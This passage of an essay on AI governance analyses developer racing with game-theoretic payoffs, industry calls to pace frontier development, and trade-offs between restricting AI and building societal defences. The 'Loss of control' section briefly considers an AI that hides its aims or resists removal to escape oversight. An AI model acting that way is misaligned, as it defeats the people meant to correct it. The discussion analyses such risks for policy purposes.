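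The more developers there are, the harder it is for any of them to be confident that all the others will hold back. If a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is just under two thirds, so she should race if a single racer is enough to make the arrangement fail.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for any possible p. Even if she were certain that her rival would hold back, she would get 5 by racing and 4 by holding back too. The analyst's forecast would be correct but not self-fulfilling, because both developers would have raced without it. An encouraging speech would not change their choices either.

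### What makes racing worth it?

Whether racing alone is worth 3 or 5 depends largely on how dangerous the developer thinks AI is. Suppose winning alone is worth 6 if she keeps control of her AI and nothing if she loses it, and that the other payoffs stay fixed for simplicity. If she thinks there is a one-in-two chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 3. If she thinks the chance is one in six, it is worth 5. The dividing line between the two games is a one-in-three chance. Believing that AI is dangerous helps only if both developers believe it. If only one thinks the risk is low, he will race anyway, and the other should then race too.

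*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that states are in the first game, which it calls a trust dilemma. Supporters of a national race to superintelligence usually assume that winning would bring a decisive military advantage. But if rivals believe that too, they have reason to attack the project before it succeeds. An AI that improves fast enough to be decisive is especially hard to control, and one that stays under control could give its owners enough power to destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also concludes that racing is not in even the likely winner's interests.

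These arguments apply most strongly to governments seeking military dominance. A company that only wants a larger share of the business software market may expect a smaller prize and much less danger, so its choices may look more like those in the second game. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes racing in roughly this way, as something that can benefit each participant in the short term but leave everyone worse off.

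Governments can change the payoffs in the second game. If a law cuts every racer's payoff by 1.5, racing alone is worth 3.5 and racing together 0.5, so restraint is the better choice whenever p is above one half. If the penalty is greater than 2, restraint is always better. But legislators who think no rule can work won't pass the law or fund the monitoring devices needed to enforce it. Pessimism can therefore be self-fulfilling because it prevents preparation, even where it doesn't affect developers' choices.

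Whether a pessimistic verdict causes a race depends on whether a developer gains more by racing while others hold back than by everyone holding back, how close developers are to changing their minds, and how much the verdict influences them. A government that already sees only a 10% chance of Chinese restraint would race with or without another pessimistic report. Anyone who claims that pessimism did the damage by discouraging a law would have to show that the law would otherwise have passed and worked.

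### Is China racing?

In their 2018 paper "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race carried risks beyond those of an actual race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) builds on their paper, arguing that a race makes safety precautions and cooperation less likely whether it is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". It also maintains that, in practice, an AI race had long since begun.

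Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in 2025, concluding that people associated with the United States had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes this conclusion and adds that China may feel compelled to race if the story becomes widely accepted. In the game, this is the drop from 0.7 to 0.6. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race is mainly between American companies.

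There is still good evidence of competition. Chinese developers have kept their open models within months of the American frontier, and since 2017 China's government has aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. Neither fact proves that it wants superintelligence for lasting dominance, which is the narrower claim Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also quotes a news column reporting that senior Biden officials privately kept returning to the need to stay ahead of China. If Washington believed it was in a race, that belief gave it a reason to compete whether or not China was racing.

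If the real race is mostly between American companies, the optimists have a stronger case, because Congress can bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with one law but can't bind a company in Hangzhou.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts questioned the arms-race comparison in a December 2022 essay, "Let's think about slowing down AI". In an ordinary arms race, a country that falls behind is at the mercy of the winner. But if advanced AI would probably destroy everyone, including whoever built it, a country would gain little by joining the race, even if others had already joined.

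The United States developed the atomic bomb partly because it feared it was in a race with Germany. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt, written mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, which warned that an atomic bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czech mines. The warning helped lead to the Manhattan Project, though only after the slow start that Ord describes. Technology and Society notes that Germany never mounted a sustained effort. Roosevelt's advisers couldn't have known that, and their caution was reasonable. But the American bomb then spurred on the Soviet programme, so the mistaken fear of a race with Germany helped to intensify one with the Soviet Union.

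### Forecasts that prevent themselves

A forecast can also make itself false. Merton called this a suicidal prophecy. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers. There are nine today. He gave the warning while defending talks on a nuclear test ban, so he presumably hoped it would help prevent that outcome.

It is uncertain whether Kennedy's warning mattered. Treaties were only one of the reasons so few countries acquired the bomb, and his number may have been too high from the start. To show that the warning mattered, a historian would need evidence that officials acted because of it.

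Kennedy and Einstein both warned of the spread of nuclear weapons, but Kennedy wanted a treaty, while Einstein, in his letter, asked the government to speed up research. People who warn that AI is hard to control face the same choice, and urging a country to build it first is likely to have a different effect from calling for inspections.

Optimism can defeat itself too. Suppose a government is confident, and right, that it can control AI through chips, so it sees no hurry. While it waits, better algorithms may shrink the training runs it meant to control until inspectors can no longer find them and controlling chips no longer works.

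### Changing what rivals expect

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development. They wanted the option of a slowdown but did not ask for an immediate one, and wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

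John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the game, two developers who each privately prefer joint restraint may still race because neither knows what the other wants. A public list of signatories from rival companies could help them find out, although employees don't decide whether their companies race.

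Amodei does have that power at Anthropic. In September he called for slower progress, giving two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A pause in 2023 would have made little sense, argued Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

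1. Each company gives outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. That step is also meant to make the other two possible, since evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises.

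Amodei's rivals mostly welcomed his essay. Sam Altman agreed with it, promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, and said the companies needn't wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law (The Indian Express, *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed independent auditors but didn't want a handful of companies to control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" (Yeni Şafak, *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*). Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", then added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If Musk is right, companies could agree with Amodei without slowing research inside their laboratories, where the worst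 incidents of 2026 began.

President Trump has encouraged the opposite expectation. He revoked Biden's AI order when he took office in 2025, made American dominance in AI an official aim, and still opposed global rules in November 2026. A Chinese official trying to predict American policy has more reason to listen to him than to Amodei.

Chinese suspicion of the proposed slowdown is also understandable. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and insists that China must not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. For China, joint restraint on those terms might mean staying in second place. If that lowers China's payoff for joint restraint in the first game from 4 to 2.5, it does better by racing whatever the United States does. But Xi has called for coordination on safety, so his government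 may value an agreement more than this calculation suggests, or it may hope for better terms.

### Who gains from each story?

A developer deciding how much to believe a rival's statement should ask whether he would have made it even if it were false. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that he will hold back. The table uses invented probabilities to show how three actions should change her estimate.

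| Rival's action | Chance if he will hold back | Chance if he will race | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An essay that improves his image | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| An essay that loses him some customers | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| A delay of several months to his next model | 50% | 10% | 88% |

She learns nothing from the first essay because a rival who planned to race would be just as likely to publish it. The second barely takes her past two thirds, and the long delay is much more persuasive.

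Several people suspect that Amodei's essay is of the first kind. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that commercial competition makes it more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown can protect the company in the lead. Even Musk, who supports Amodei's call, has a commercial tie to Anthropic, which rents a great deal of data-centre capacity from him, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Altman, however, said the same day that safety concerns made it unwise for OpenAI to sell shares that year, a decision that may have hurt his company.

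A company that persuades Congress that an AI race is unavoidable can keep building with fewer rules and blame China for the risk. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms use the language of national security to resist regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, for example, announced a 2025 hearing by contrasting faster innovation with "European-style regulations".

None of this shows which story is true. A bank's competitor might gain from a rumour that the bank was insolvent, but customers would still need to see the accounts to know whether it was.

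### Has anyone slowed down?

In the clearest change since September, Anthropic agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices, and OpenAI promised the same kind of access on the day Amodei's essay appeared. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, so it might have acted anyway, but it matched its rival's promise within hours, which suggests that the essay at least affected the timing. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has fully kept its promise, because both have trade secrets to protect.

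There is less evidence that statements have slowed the work itself. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September training pause followed a security failure, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic admit slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is better evidence, because the company says no incident prompted it. But the delay shows that Amodei acted on his own argument, not that he persuaded a rival to slow down.

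Anthropic also stopped newly trained frontier models from helping to improve their successors for 14 days, although Amodei recommended a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days (The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). He presents these measures as experiments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so rivals can't count on them lasting, especially after Anthropic weakened its earlier promise to pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead. Someone who thinks China would join a pause could reply that calling it infeasible helps to make it so. But his other reasons include the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, so he might oppose a pause even if China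 agreed to one.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised the central difficulty on the same day, 30 November, when they argued that without shared standards, a laboratory that slows down can't know whether others are doing the same. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, measured partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they named no one to check compliance and no penalty for breaking the limits. Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures.

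Evaluators inside every frontier company could supply some of the missing information by telling each company whether the others had started a large training run. Developers then wouldn't have to guess from essays whether their rivals were holding back. The companies would first have to allow this, and competition law might also have to change.

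## Should governments restrict AI, build defences, or do both?

Governments have to choose policies while people still dispute whether AI is governable, so the useful part of each verdict is its estimate of how likely a particular rule is to work. Optimists tend to favour restrictions on who may build, hold or use AI, while pessimists tend to accept that AI will spread and favour defences meant to reduce the harm it can do.

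### Deterrence, clubs, monopolies and a halt

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed separate plans for dealing with terrorists and rival powers. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they want non-proliferation. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* divides this into three parts: governments track advanced chips, developers lock down model weights, and technical safeguards make models less useful to attackers. For rival powers, they rely on "mutual assured AI malfunction", the threat to sabotage a rival's AI project, which could escalate from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This plan doesn't need a treaty, but the saboteurs would have to find the project in time and be willing to risk a war. They would be too late if the owner had already copied the weights elsewhere.

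Under the NPT+ plan of Emery-Xu and colleagues, a small club of powers keeps the most advanced AI and shares its benefits. The plan depends on the members' discipline. Companies that want to sell the technology will press for looser rules, and great powers tend to ignore violations by their friends. Members may also relax the rules once the danger seems smaller, as Western governments did after the Cold War when they replaced CoCom, their strict system of export controls, with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement.

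Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine an international monopoly, modelled on the 1946 plan for atomic energy. A single international body would control the most advanced AI, probably by controlling the supply of advanced chips. Inspectors would then only need to find out whether anyone else had a large cluster, not what each cluster was computing. If the body got far enough ahead, rivals might stop trying to catch up. The danger is that a state, or the body's own staff, could take it over. One proposed safeguard gives each major power a digital key, so that no training run can start unless all of them agree. A cruder safeguard is to put the data centres where any major power could easily attack them.

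Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would stop everyone. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Its main rules are:

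- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.
- Nobody may do research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.
- Members put pressure on violators through diplomacy and sanctions, and may disrupt a dangerous project by other means if those fail.

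People could keep using existing models, but the limits on new ones would be strict. Kimi K2.5, the open Chinese model described earlier, took nearly six times as much training as the treaty would allow.

The ban on research is the most unusual part. MIRI wants it because better algorithms would let a few unmonitored chips train capable models much faster. At the chip speed used earlier, 16 such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. If algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, after three years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about 67 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead have experts lower the FLOP limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Research could continue, but inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips.

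Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, so they propose working towards the treaty in stages, starting with transparency. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home while it negotiates a worldwide ban. He warns in Persuasion that within a few years, building superintelligence may take so few resources that no one could monitor it.

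### Living with AI that has spread

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an AI ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes a first harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions act on the first two stages, while societal adaptation acts on the last three by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against the first harm or remedying its effects.

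In one of their examples, a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's employees into giving away access to secret files. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, which may prevent the attempt. It can give very few people access to the files and train employees to spot such emails, so that the attempt fails. It can also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign government that buys the stolen files can't rely on them. The company can take all these measures without knowing which AI the criminal used or who built it.

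Toner distinguishes rules for the most advanced models at any given time from rules for any model with a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The second kind become harder to enforce each year as the ability gets cheaper to develop. She therefore wants governments to treat the period between when the first model gains a dangerous ability and when such models become widespread as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time to prepare.

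Suppose power companies need nine months to secure their systems, and a dangerous ability reaches open models four months after it first appears. If the companies learn of the ability only when it appears, they are five months short. Toner suggests giving them more time by forecasting the ability before it appears and delaying its spread. A forecast three months ahead and a two-month delay would give them the nine months they need. She supports brief delays but thinks that trying to block an ability's spread indefinitely would be ineffective and highly invasive.

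Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue for resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", and defend it again in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Their main precedent is computer security. For years, free programs have found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these programs too, but defenders had better access to their own systems and used them routinely. The internet's early years were much rougher. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 15-year-olds brought down major websites, and they don't expect the arrival of AI to go smoothly either.

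In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, applies a similar idea to technology in general. He wants people to develop technology faster but favour the kinds that help them defend themselves over the kinds that help them do harm. He also wants this development to be decentralised and democratic, which is very different from an international monopoly. But he too worries that superintelligent AI could end in doom or leave people permanently powerless.

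Bengio and colleagues call current efforts to make society resilient to AI "uneven and largely untested".

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can combine restriction and defence by letting defenders use a powerful model before everyone else. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing frontier models in stages for this reason. Defenders gain from AI overall if their models can find and repair flaws faster than the models available to attackers can exploit them.

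In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model was skilled at cyberattacks. Through Project Glasswing, it let selected organisations use the model to look for flaws in important software. The limited release of Mythos 5 in June followed the same approach.

Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient. Large technology companies can make good use of a head start, but many schools, hospitals and small government agencies have nobody to do the work. Flaws must also be repaired carefully once they are found, and rushed repairs were behind the American failures of November 2026. A hospital that can safely update its machines only twice a year may get much less than four months' benefit from a four-month head start.

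Early access also partly answers the objection that restrictions slow defenders down. The objection is sound. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 in June on the government's order, people using it to protect computer systems lost it too. A government can reduce this harm by exempting defenders from the start, but then somebody has to decide who counts as a defender, and those abroad or in small organisations are the easiest to overlook.

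### A calculation of expected losses

A simple calculation shows how a verdict on governability might determine the choice of policy. Suppose AI will cause an expected harm of 100, in any unit, if governments do nothing. A restriction costs 10 and has a probability p of working, in which case it removes 80% of the harm. Defence also costs 10 and is certain to remove 40%. The total loss is the cost of the policy plus the harm that remains:

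- Restriction alone: 10 + 100 − 80p, or 110 − 80p.
- Defence alone: 10 + 60, or 70.
- Both: the two policies cost 20. Defence leaves a harm of 60, and restriction removes 48p of that on average, so the total is 80 − 48p.

Tom ended up 29% confident that governments can hold frontier developers to binding limits, and Maria 62%. The table uses these two figures and three others as values of p.

| Chance that restriction works (p) | Restriction alone | Defence alone | Both |
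|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 102.0 | 70.0 | 75.2 |
| 0.29 (Tom) | 86.8 | 70.0 | 66.1 |
| 0.50 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 56.0 |
| 0.62 (Maria) | 60.4 | 70.0 | 50.2 |
| 0.95 | 34.0 | 70.0 | 34.4 |

Doing both is best whenever p is between about 0.21 and 0.94, so Tom and Maria should support the same policy even though they disagree about whether AI is governable. A restriction isn't worth paying for if someone is so pessimistic that their p falls below this range, and defence isn't worth paying for if they are nearly certain that the restriction will work, which puts their p above it.

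### What the agreement depends on

This result assumes that governments can do both. If they have the money or political attention for only one, the choice changes at p = 0.5. Tom would then choose defence and Maria restriction, so they would disagree again. Kapoor and Narayanan think something like this happens in practice. Resilience requires laws, funding and cooperation between many agencies, which the American government finds difficult. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and many people find it satisfying to put the burden on the firms that created the risk. Restriction may therefore crowd out defence even when the budget could cover both.

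The calculation also assumes that defence removes the same share of the harm whether or not restriction works. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change | Doing both is best when p is |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 to 0.94 |
| If restriction works, defence removes nothing more | 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Restriction hampers defenders, so they remove only 20% | 0.47 to 0.63 |
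| If restriction works, defenders gain time and remove 60% | Above 0.19 |
| Defence has only a 50% chance of working | 0.16 to 0.63 |
| Restriction costs 30 instead of 10 | 0.63 to 0.94 |
| The expected harm is 1,000 instead of 100 | Above 0.02 |

The third and fourth rows show why the design of a restriction matters. Moderate optimists and pessimists agree only within a narrow range if the rule hampers defenders, but that range becomes wider than before if the rule gives defenders time.

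The last two rows reflect a real disagreement. Someone who expects AI to bring large benefits will assign a high cost to restriction, and at a cost of 30 even Maria would narrowly prefer defence alone. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify their treaty. Anyone who accepts that figure should want to add a restriction even if it will probably fail. People who agree about whether AI can be governed can therefore disagree about policy because they disagree about the danger.

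### Cyberattacks

The calculation's assumptions fit some threats better than others. They fit computer security fairly well, because defenders have many ways to reduce the harm. Bernardi and colleagues suggest international agreements to catch cyberterrorists, AI that finds and repairs flaws, and backup power for hospitals, which helps even if every other defence fails.

A restriction would help less here over the long run, because the ability to break into a particular kind of system is fixed in Toner's sense and so will become cheap and spread. If defence could remove 60% of the harm from cyberattacks, doing both would be best only with p above 0.31, which is slightly higher than Tom's estimate. He might still support a short delay, which has smaller drawbacks than a permanent restriction and is more likely to work.

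Scher and colleagues object that even if defenders win in the end, they may suffer badly first, because AI may become able to attack important systems before anyone has used it to secure them. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access, and Toner largely accepts it. She warns that new techniques could suddenly make models that are already widespread much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer.

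### Biological weapons

The idea that attack takes fewer resources than defence is more worrying for biological weapons. One person might release a pathogen once, while a country would have to protect everyone all the time. Scher and colleagues say defence against biological weapons may be "infeasibly difficult", and they think superintelligence would very likely produce at least one technology that is this hard to defend against.

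Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs more than information. He also needs materials, access to special equipment and practical skills that are hard to learn from text. Defenders have a chance to stop him at each step. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. This defence is also a restriction, but it applies to DNA instead of AI, and it creates a physical chokepoint that AI software lacks.

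The chokepoint is far from secure. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a finding that 94% of countries have no national oversight of biological research that could also be used to cause harm. They also describe how researchers at a small drug company used AI to search for toxic molecules and found 40,000 within hours, including known nerve agents. Finding a molecule on a computer is much easier than making it, so the result strengthens the case for monitoring the steps needed to make one.

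Toner adds measures that help after a pathogen is released, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring and vaccines that work against many strains. These would also help in a natural pandemic, so governments would benefit from the spending even if no terrorist ever used AI. But some take years to build, and she thinks the buffer has already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. Removing virology from a model's knowledge could gain time, but it would make the model less useful to students and to scientists fighting disease.

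Both policies therefore seem worthwhile against biological weapons, but the assumption that defence is certain to work is weakest where a single failure could kill millions. A defence that reduces deaths by 40% on average is less reassuring if it stops four attacks out of ten than if it makes every attack 40% less deadly.

### Loss of control

Defences help least if the danger is an AI system that escapes human control. People have long experience of adapting to criminals with better tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Toner says her argument doesn't cover this danger.

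Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual handover, in which companies, governments and armies leave more and more decisions to AI because it seems to make them better. Governments could limit automation in critical roles until a system has proved trustworthy, require human approval for the most serious decisions, and remove an AI system that does harm, much as competition authorities step in against companies. These measures work only if people notice the problem and still have the power to act. An AI system that could hide its aims or resist removal would defeat the later measures.

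If defence could remove only 5% of the harm, it would not be worth its cost of 10. The choice would then be between restriction and doing nothing, and restriction would be better whenever p was above 0.125. Scher and colleagues take roughly this position, calling a halt the only acceptable answer to the risk of AI takeover.

Restriction is also technically easier here than against terrorists, because the first system capable of escaping control will probably come from one of the few frontier developers. Toner, who opposes indefinite non-proliferation as a way to stop terrorists, thinks chip controls and monitoring devices could be useful for frontier agreements. The difficulty is political. The United States and China would have to restrain themselves, and great powers have no clear record of giving up powerful military technology they can't replace. Someone who doubts that hacking tools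 can be kept from criminals can therefore consistently be more hopeful about limiting the largest training runs, if they think both governments could come to fear those runs.

### The power that restriction creates

Any authority strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also abuse its power. Under the MIRI treaty, officials would monitor computing centres, interview researchers and decide which research was legal. An international monopoly would concentrate even more power, and NPT+ would divide countries into those that have the best AI and those that depend on them for it. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that each new model will give governments a reason to control more of what people may build and publish. They ask supporters of restriction to say in advance where they would stop, for example whether they would ban open models or require approval for every release.

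Scher and colleagues accept that a government could misuse parts of their treaty, but argue that the alternative is worse. On the present course, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they would share control between countries, define officials' powers narrowly and make their work transparent.

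This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and give its owners that much power. Someone who expects slower progress would be accepting a definite increase in state power to prevent a concentration of private power that might never happen. The reply is also a weak defence of restrictions meant only to stop terrorists, which would have to intrude further into ordinary life as dangerous models came to need fewer chips. A rule that covers only the largest clusters affects a few companies, but a ban on any model that could help a hacker might eventually require officials to inspect home computers.
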